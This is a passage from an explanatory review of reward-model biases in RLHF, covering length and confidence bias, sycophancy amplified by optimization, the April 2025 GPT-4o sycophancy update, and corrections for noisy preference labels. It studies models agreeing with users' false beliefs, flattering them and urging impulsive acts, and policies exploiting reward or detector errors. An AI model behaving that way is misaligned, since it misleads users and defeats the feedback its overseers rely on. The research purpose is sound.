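which removes the part of h that lies along p, and the network computes its score from the rest. (Here p has length 1.) The correction brought results for long and short answers closer together in all five models, left accuracy on short answers nearly unchanged, and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point. Similar corrections greatly reduced the penalty for doubt and partly reduced the effect of option order.

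A reward model that scores better on such tests may not select better answers. When the reward models were used to choose the best of 64 answers to math problems, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. All of this gain came from the older model, whose accuracy rose from 32.8 to 36.4 percent, while the four newer ones changed by at most 0.2 points.

This approach doesn't fix two other biases. On questions that reward models otherwise got right, they favored answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Removing the direction for agreement often made the models less likely to favor agreement with users who were right. The reward models also favored or penalized the writing styles of particular language models. The correlation between reward and how typical an answer is of a given language model averaged only about 0.1 in absolute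 value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of the ten language models tested. Fein and colleagues argue that no single direction can isolate style because style is tied to content.

### Suppressing one feature can shift reliance to another

Correcting for one feature can make another more important. Suppose a reward model gives undeserved bonuses for both length and confidence. If developers remove the length bonus, training still rewards the policy for sounding confident. Cutting hedges makes its answers sound more confident, and the shorter answers no longer lose a length bonus. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution.

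They tested it by training a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, using the leading reward model from the study of persistent biases to score its answers. Two of the same researchers led that study. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. The table shows averages over four runs at each setting. The factual questions come from TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer and states how confident it is. The multiple-choice questions come from MMLU.

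| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on factual questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became less accurate and slightly more confident. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the change. The multiple-choice score held steady, which suggests that the model was not damaged generally, but a developer who checked only that score could easily have missed the problem.

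The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for bias substitution. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. Results also varied considerably across the four runs, and the confidence interval for accuracy under the stronger penalty was 29 to 52 percent.

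Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out bias substitution, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The simplified case in their proof makes the reason visible. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as length and confidence, and the features of the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution. Removing the weight on length then changes the average confidence of the trained policy by

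− (weight on length × covariance of length and confidence) / β,

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The covariance is negative if the starting policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident. In that case, removing a length bonus makes the trained policy more confident. With another starting policy the covariance might be zero, and confidence would stay the same. The reward model, the correction and the test answers can be identical in both cases, so any score computed from them is identical too.

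The remedy is to examine what the policy writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that it is enough to measure the true quality of these answers and every undesirable feature, including those the correction didn't target. This guarantee covers only the features that are measured. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all these measurements, and quality fell for five of them in at least one reported setting.

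One of these five corrections reduced the length bias it measured but did not improve selection between answers to the same prompt. It estimates how reward rises with length across all answers and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, this reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. That correlation is calculated across answers to different prompts, but best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation grew slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and it grew for three of the four newer models. On the mathematics problems, the correction lowered the accuracy of the AllenAI model's selections from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

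### Labels, pairs and pretrained models

The critics argue that binary labels cause biases like these, but a reward model's preferences also depend on which pairs its developers sampled and which pretrained language model it started from. No experiment here measures how much of the bias comes from each source, though some change one source while holding others fixed.

In the worked example, binary labels allow confounding but don't cause it on their own. If the accurate answer were longer in exactly half of the pairs, the length bonus would be log(0.5 / 0.5), which is zero, even with the same annotators and the same kind of label. Recording the strength of each preference wouldn't solve the problem either. If annotators rated the accurate answer 5 points better every time, the longer answer would still come out 2 points better on average (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). The label here lacks the reason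 for the choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tests the effect of adding a short written reason to each comparison between recorded behaviors of an agent. The added reasons made reward models much less likely to reward irrelevant features, so the missing reason does contribute to the bias.

Asking for a comparison at all may also draw attention to the wrong features. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added features to answers that AI judges like but that don't improve the answer. This reversed about 35 percent of the judges' pairwise preferences, compared with 9 percent when they scored each answer separately. The gap may overstate the difference between the formats, because a small change can reverse a close comparison while barely changing either score. The experiment did not test human annotators. Comparisons that also recorded the size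 of the preference would have the same weakness.

The choice of training pairs appears to affect length bias a great deal. The older and newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested all learned from preferences between answers, but they have opposite length biases. The newer ones learned from data curated to remove the old bias. Two of the newer models start from the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama but had different developers and training data. Accuracy on padded answers fell by 7.5 points for one and 25.0 for the other. Two Skywork models of that size, trained with the same procedure but from different pretrained models, Llama and Qwen, differed less, with drops of 7.5 and 13.9 points. These are single comparisons, and the two developers' methods may have differed in other ways.

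Rebalancing the pairs doesn't always remove the length bias, however, and it can make the reward model less accurate. According to Lamparth and colleagues, when Singhal and colleagues balanced three datasets by length, the correlation between reward and length almost disappeared in two of them but hardly changed in the third. In one of the two datasets where the correlation almost disappeared, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to guessing. Much of the model's accuracy had apparently come from length, and the balanced labels didn't teach it enough about quality to make up for the loss.

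The pretrained model's influence on a reward model is clearest in the values reflected in its scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. The pretrained models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

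Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from both families on the same preference pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In a separate series with up to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the difference, and roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it. Models built on Qwen still differed from the other two families after 100,000 pairs. A difference also remained between two models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though those researchers had deliberately preserved some of the pretrained model's abilities.

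These experiments measured preferences for single words about values, so they don't show how much of the bias toward length or jargon comes from pretraining. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect in full answers, where reward models slightly favor text written by the language model they started from, or by a related model, even when models trained on different data are compared separately. The training data also has an effect, since models trained on preferences from the Tülu project favored Tülu's answers more than models trained on Skywork's preferences did.

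Reward models may keep biases from pretraining partly because preference labels don't record why annotators chose an answer. Few annotators choose between two answers because one mentions love and the other freedom, so most labels are equally consistent with a preference for either word, and training does little to change the preference the model started with. The same could be true of length in the Skywork collection, where the reward models favored longer answers even though the labels apparently didn't. Testing this would require training different pretrained models on the same pairs, once with only the choices and once with the annotators' reasons included, then measuring their preferences on counterfactual pairs.

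## How a bias shared by annotators is learned and amplified

A reward model can learn to favor long answers even when annotators never choose an answer for its length. Annotators may also prefer the worse answer, and a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will then prefer it too. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that it probably does. One answer agrees and another corrects the user. If most annotators choose the answer that agrees, because it sounds supportive or because they share the belief, the labels accurately record a preference for a false answer.

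### Evidence in preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that annotators prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used only these features to predict which answer the annotators chose. The predictions were correct for 71.3 percent of held-out pairs, about the same as for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and being truthful also helped an answer win.

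In a second experiment, crowdworkers without internet access compared two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One reply explained the mistake, and the other, sycophantic reply argued persuasively that the user was right. People usually chose the truthful reply, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher for 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions. The crowdworkers were judging someone else's belief, so those who chose the sycophantic reply were probably persuaded more often than flattered. The sycophantic replies were also unusually persuasive, since each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model.

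Annotators may be responding to tone as much as to agreement. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Agreeing with the user is also often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

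| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. The clearest sign of a harmful bias is in Chatbot Arena, where people voting on answers to their own prompts strongly favored those that endorsed invalid moral claims. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values in five countries, slightly favored answers that challenged such claims. Like Chatbot Arena's voters, they chose an answer without recording how much better it was, so recording only choices doesn't by itself produce sycophancy. The three datasets differ in their prompts and answers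 as well as their annotators, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn to favor agreement with users even when annotators choose it only where it is accurate. Suppose users are right in 80 percent of prompts and annotators always choose the accurate answer. A reward model that can't detect whether the user is right will give agreement a bonus of log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The same confounding gives length its bonus. Adding more prompts from mistaken users would reduce the agreement bonus, but wouldn't help if annotators prefer agreement when the user is wrong.

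### How optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a preference in the labels makes the policy more sycophantic. They start with a fixed reward model and an idealized version of RLHF that multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(k·r), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and k is the optimization pressure, which rises as the penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens.

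Let A equal 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for any prompt,

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(k·r)) / E[e^(k·r)],

where the covariance and the average E are taken over the starting model's answers. The denominator is always positive. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(k·r) than correcting ones.

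Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points above every correcting one, and the pressure is 4. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(4 × 0.5), or 7.39. The new agreement rate is

(0.3 × 7.39) / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7) = 0.76.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that 62 percent of annotators prefer the agreeing answer. The policy amplifies this preference. It now agrees 76 percent of the time, and at a pressure of 10 it would agree 98 percent.

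The result also depends on how often the model agrees with the user before optimization. If it agreed only 1 percent of the time, the same gap and a pressure of 4 would raise the rate to 7 percent. Shapira and colleagues note that optimization has little agreement to amplify if the model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes.

Best-of-N similarly multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Agreement therefore rises when it is more common among the top-scoring answers than among the rest. With N = 64, the multiplier is about 34 for an answer at the 99th percentile and practically zero for one at the median.

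### How annotators' choices create the reward gap

The reward gap between agreement and correction comes from the labels. To isolate their effect, Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. For each pair of answers, one agreeing with the false belief and one correcting it, they convert the share p of annotators who prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting answers exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

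Agreeing answers can win most of these pairs without meeting this condition. Suppose ten agreeing answers each face the same correction. Nine are mildly flattering and win 55 percent of the votes, which gives log-odds of 0.20. The tenth encourages the user to do something dangerous and wins only 2 percent, which gives −3.89. The average is

(9 × 0.20 − 3.89) / 10 = −0.21.

One heavy loss outweighs nine narrow wins, so the agreeing answers have a lower average reward than the correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even if annotators prefer the agreeing answer in nearly all comparisons, provided the rare losses are severe enough.

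The average reward determines whether agreement rises or falls only when optimization is weak. If the starting model agrees 30 percent of the time and produces these ten answers equally often, a pressure of 0.1 lowers the agreement rate to 29.7 percent, while a pressure of 4 raises it to 46 percent. Strong optimization almost eliminates the dangerous answer, so its low score no longer matters, and favors the nine flattering answers that score slightly higher than the correction. Shapira and colleagues warn that the direction can change with pressure, and give an example of the opposite case, in which a few correcting answers with very high rewards eventually reduce agreement as pressure increases.

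Real choices rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so they also prove a version that allows for error. Suppose every true and predicted probability lies between 10 and 90 percent, and the reward model's predictions for these pairs are off by 2 percentage points on average. Agreeing answers are then guaranteed a higher average reward if their average log-odds of winning are above 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or 0.22. If every pair had the same win rate, the agreeing answers would need about 56 percent of the votes.

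Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may lean toward agreement because they find it kinder or because they hold the same false belief as the user. They conjecture that the shared belief has the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but nobody has tested it by giving the same pairs to the people who wrote the prompts and to others.

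### Testing the prediction

To find out how often reward models favor agreement with the user, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to questions from existing tests. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to correct mistakes. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

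The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, the reward models gave corrective answers the higher average score.

The researchers next divided the prompts by the direction of this tilt and had a different language model answer them with best-of-N. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This matches the prediction, but some agreement was almost inevitable because the same reward model measured the tilt and chose the answers. The test does show that a tilt measured on answers written on request also predicts how best-of-N changes sycophancy in another model's ordinary answers. That other model was also more sycophantic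 after reinforcement learning than before.

The 30 to 40 percent figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The two instructions probably changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional tone. A reward model that scores encouraging language or long answers higher could therefore appear to favor agreement. The tests also used fairly small reward models, and those used to train commercial chatbots may behave differently.

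### What preference training adds

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that models acquire most of their sycophancy before preference training. They tested three models whose developers had released versions from after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after preference training. The table shows each version's sycophancy in percent. The factual test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. The opinion test measures how often it adopts the user's views, and the social test covers behavior such as excessive validation in personal advice.

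| Test and model | Pretraining | Example answers | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Factual, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Factual, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Social, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
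| Social, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Social, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This result is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which predicts increases on some prompts, decreases on others, and only small increases in models that already agree most of the time. But it counts against the common view that preference labels are the main source of sycophancy.

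Yang and colleagues identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanies agreement with the user. In all three models' preference data, this pattern was stronger on average for chosen answers than for rejected ones, so the labels were not neutral. They also acknowledge that larger models had written many of the example answers. Those larger models had already been through preference training, so some of their annotators' bias may have passed to the smaller models before their own preference training began. The developers used DPO or a related method for preference training, so the results don't directly test training against a separate reward model.

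Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied amplification during reinforcement learning, using an AI judge in place of human annotators. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favor sycophancy. Another AI model wrote grading instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a judge that emphasized the value, and again with a judge that favored its opposite.

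After 10 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points more common with the emphasized values. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps and 2.95 after 1,000. Optimization therefore increased the effect of the judge's bias, although it remained modest. The researchers had also selected the values to produce this effect, and with 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

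### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

penalty = max( 0, (1/k) × log(m₁ / m₀) ),

where m₁ is the average of e^(k·r) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over its correcting answers. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5 and a pressure of 4, m₁ / m₀ is e², so the penalty is 0.5. It cancels the gap exactly, and the agreement rate stays at 30 percent. In the example with ten agreeing answers, the penalty at the same pressure is 0.17, even though those answers already have the lower average reward.

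The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the reward model ranks agreeing answers against each other or correcting answers against each other. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy. But it is no less sycophantic than the starting model either, so a model that agreed with false beliefs 30 percent of the time before training will still do so 30 percent of the time afterward.

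The formula also requires a program that reliably detects agreement during training, and it applies only to prompts that express a false belief, so a person or program has to identify those prompts. Users often imply beliefs without stating them, as when they ask why experts lie about climate change, and an answer can endorse a belief just by failing to question it. Any detector will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them, much as policies exploit errors in reward models. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one average penalty for all prompts with false beliefs.

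Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a policy this way, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a similar idea with best-of-N sampling in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a simple classifier to recognize sycophancy from a model's internal activity and subtracted its score from the reward, which made the selected answers less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues think the harder problem is reducing sycophancy without losing the other benefits of preference training.

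### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, showed how user feedback can contribute to sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

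The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

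A new signal might reverse which behavior the combined reward favors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores correction 0.4 points above agreement, while the new signal, user ratings, scores agreement 0.6 points above correction. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, correction leads by 0.20 points. If the two signals have equal weight, agreement leads by 0.10 points, and optimization starts to favor it.

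OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The user trial could not have exposed a bias in the thumbs ratings if its users shared that bias.

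The episode is weaker evidence about pairwise labels than about user feedback in general, because a thumbs-up, though binary, rates one answer rather than comparing two. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

### Why more labels or finer labels don't remove the bias

Shapira and colleagues' result already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more labels from the same annotators would not remove the reward for agreement, as with any systematic bias. Taking a majority vote among annotators can strengthen the bias. If each of five people independently chooses the agreeing answer 62 percent of the time, the majority will choose it 72 percent of the time. A reward model trained on majority votes would learn a reward gap of 0.93, compared with 0.49 from individual labels. The effect reverses if most people prefer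 the truth. When each person chooses the agreeing answer 40 percent of the time, the majority of five chooses it only 32 percent of the time. Sharma and colleagues suggest using more annotators as one way to improve reward models. Their results indicate that this would work best on easy misconceptions, which people were good at rejecting. People were less reliable on hard ones, so the majority is more likely to be wrong there.

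Graded labels from the same annotators would contain the bias too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate answers about personal conflicts on a scale from 1 to 7. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a dispute in which other people had judged the user to be in the wrong, followed by either a sycophantic or a more critical answer. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in both experiments (0.64 points in the first and 0.46 in the second). A reward model trained to predict these ratings would score sycophantic answers about half a point higher.

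The sycophantic answers also made the participants who rated them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Someone persuaded that they did nothing wrong is unlikely to mark down the answer that persuaded them, whether they are asked to choose between answers or score them.

Finer labels could still help with extreme cases. In the example with ten agreeing answers, an annotator could give the dangerous one a very low score, and the reward model would no longer have to infer how bad it is from how rarely it wins. But the annotators narrowly prefer the other nine answers to the correction, so their scores would still favor those nine.

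## Correcting errors in binary labels

Developers can correct for labeling errors in their existing binary labels without collecting finer ones. They can adjust the loss function, reverse suspect labels or leave them out of training, all of which cost much less than new annotation. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the errors. The simplest assume one known error rate for the whole dataset, and the most elaborate estimate a separate rate for every example.

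### One known error rate for every label

Suppose a developer believes that a share e of the labels are wrong. Label smoothing trains the reward model as if each label were right with probability 1 − e:

smoothed loss = (1 − e) × loss on the given label + e × loss on the reversed label.

With e = 0.1, the best prediction for a pair with one label is a 90 percent chance of the recorded choice, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. Widening the gap beyond that no longer improves the fit, so smoothing limits overconfidence. But it doesn't recover the true gap, because labeling errors already pull the recorded share of wins toward one half, and smoothing pulls it further by the same factor, 1 − 2e.

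Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it, then rescale the result:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the given label − e × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2e).

Averaged over random errors, this equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. To see why, write L for the loss on the correct label and M for the loss on the wrong one. With probability 1 − e the recorded label is correct, and the corrected loss is [(1 − e)L − eM] / (1 − 2e). With probability e it is wrong, and L and M trade places. In the weighted average the M terms cancel, which leaves

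[(1 − e)² − e²] L / (1 − 2e) = L,

because (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e.

For example, if the reward model scores A above B by 0.5, the ordinary loss is 0.47 when the label favors A and 0.97 when it favors B. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the corrected losses are 0.22 and 1.22. When A is the correct choice, the average corrected loss is 0.75 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 1.22 = 0.47, the same as the ordinary loss for an error-free label.

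The table shows the reward gap that each loss would produce with unlimited data and a quarter of the labels wrong.

| True share preferring A | True gap | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 4.60 |

### What the correction costs

The corrected loss is right on average but varies more from label to label. If the reward gap is d, its variance is

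e(1 − e) d² / (1 − 2e)².

For a gap of 1, the variance is 0.14 at an error rate e of 10 percent, 0.75 at 25 percent, 6 at 40 percent and about 25 at 45 percent. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that leaving out the division by 1 − 2e keeps the variance bounded without changing the best solution. But the average loss then shrinks toward zero as e approaches one half, so it is just as hard to detect among the random variation as it is with the division.

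They also prove, for policies of a simple linear form, that DPO with the corrected loss needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as DPO with clean data. Random errors reduce a dataset's effective size by the same factor. The correction removes the distortion in the reward gaps, but it can't recover the information lost to the errors.

The correction also adds a constant, e / (1 − 2e), to each label's push on the reward gap. With e = 0.25 the constant is 0.5, so a label for A when A already leads by 4 points produces a push of 0.52 instead of 0.02. Wrong labels get the same constant, but they are in the minority, so the pushes still favor the correct answer on average. However, the push never falls below this constant, so a network that can memorize individual pairs could keep widening the gap on a mislabeled pair that has no second label to oppose it. The proof avoids this problem by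 assuming that the model's outputs are bounded.

### Testing the corrected loss

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their method by training GPT-2 to complete movie reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They reversed 40 percent of 10,000 labels. Ordinary DPO earned an average reward of 0.88 on these labels, compared with 0.99 on clean ones. Smoothing lowered the noisy-label result to 0.83, while the corrected loss raised it to 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the ordinary loss gave 0.78, smoothing 0.87 and the corrected loss 0.94.

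The researchers knew the error rate in this test because they had set it, and they kept only pairs with a clear difference in true reward. On HH-RLHF, where the error rate is unknown, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1 because it worked best. If errors caused all the disagreement over Anthropic's labels, the rate would be about 0.25, so 0.1 is better understood as a training setting than as a measurement. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for ordinary DPO and 39.2 percent for smoothing.

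### Finding wrong labels with ten reward models

A developer who doesn't know the error rate can try to find the wrong labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* used its ten reward models to score both answers in each pair, then subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score. The mean of the ten gaps estimates preference strength, and their spread measures how much the models differ. The mean was negative for about 25 percent of the training pairs in HH-RLHF. In one such pair, with a mean gap of −5.86, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the label favored the reply "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of study advice.

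As a check, GPT-4 relabeled the validation pairs. Its labels matched 95.6 percent of the originals among the 500 pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54.4 percent among pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4 percent among the 500 pairs with the lowest. The researchers also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data, sorted by estimated strength. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and models trained on the next two were right about half the time. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths made them about as useful as ordinary data. The highest tenth wasn't the most useful on its own, because the model fit it quickly and then overfitted.

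*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea further. It estimates preference strength from the mean gap alone and treats reversing a label as the extreme case of smoothing, in which the reversed label gets all the weight. One version of the method replaces each label with a target probability, σ(mean gap). A mean gap of 2 gives the recorded choice a target of 88 percent, a gap of 0 gives 50 percent, and −2 gives 12 percent, which largely reverses the label.

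GPT-4 then compared the resulting policy's answers with those of an ordinary RLHF policy, using 100 prompts per test. The new policy won 69 comparisons and lost 7 on prompts that invited harmful answers. On requests for help, it won 24 and lost 16, with 60 ties. Simply reversing the weakest labels gave no advantage on requests for help, with 20 wins and 20 losses.

The experiments also exposed a problem with evaluating reward models on noisy data. The ordinary reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than the corrected ones on the original validation labels, but not on validation labels that GPT-4 had cleaned. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model had learned to reproduce the labeling errors, which counted as correct under the original validation labels.

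Much of this evidence depends on GPT-4, which checked the strength estimates, cleaned the validation labels and judged the final answers. The researchers found that its judgments were highly consistent with those of human annotators. But if GPT-4 and the reward models share a bias, such as favoring longer answers, the method would appear to work even where it changed correct labels to match that bias.

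### Two reward models that filter data for each other

A reward model that selects its own training data tends to keep the labels that fit its mistakes. *Two Minds Better Than One* proposes Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models side by side to avoid this. Before each pass through the data, the method sorts the pairs from the widest reward gap to the narrowest, so that training starts with easy pairs. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. In the hardest test, with 40 percent of the labels reversed, each selection kept 70 percent of the pairs.

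With 40 percent of the labels reversed, a reward model trained this way on HH-RLHF scored 74.36 percent on RewardBench, compared with 64.42 percent for a standard one. This gain of 9.94 points was slightly smaller than the gains with 20 percent reversed (10.41 points) and with none reversed (11.10 points), so the benefit didn't depend on the added errors. A single model that used the sorted data without filtering scored 71.50 percent, so sorting alone accounts for about 7 of the 10 points. A model that filtered its own data scored 67.56 percent, which supports the argument for using a second model.

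The gain also came almost entirely from the benchmark's reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 72.5 to 86.2 percent. Accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 81.4 to 85.2 percent, but it fell from 44.1 to 34.9 percent on the harder chat questions and from 71.2 to 68.9 percent on safety. A plain average of the four scores rises by only 1.5 points, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how one combines them.

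The same experiments provide an independent test of the smoothed and corrected losses. The table shows average accuracy over five tests, which used three training datasets and included held-out pairs and RewardBench.

| Method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Smoothed loss | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| Corrected loss | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
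| Collaborative Reward Modeling | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

The corrected loss helped at low and moderate error rates but not at 40 percent, as expected if its high variance near an error rate of one half outweighs the benefit of removing the distortion. One entry behind these averages is doubtful because the paper reports identical scores in every RewardBench category for two standard models, one trained on HH-RLHF with no labels reversed and the other on UltraFeedback with 40 percent reversed.

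High loss is a fairly good sign that a label is reversed, even without a second model. With 40 percent of the labels reversed, 83 percent of the pairs with the highest loss under the collaborative method had reversed labels, compared with 78 percent under standard training. Removing the 40 percent of pairs with the highest loss would leave an error rate of about 11 percent with the collaborative method and 15 percent with standard training. However, the labels were reversed at random, which made the errors easier to detect than mistakes that depend on the content of the answers.

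### Leaving out labels that contradict similar examples

When errors are more common on some examples than others, one option is to compare each label with the labels of similar examples. Pan and colleagues do this in SelectiveRM, which they tested alongside their estimates of error rates in public datasets. The method works on single answers labeled good or bad, not on pairs.

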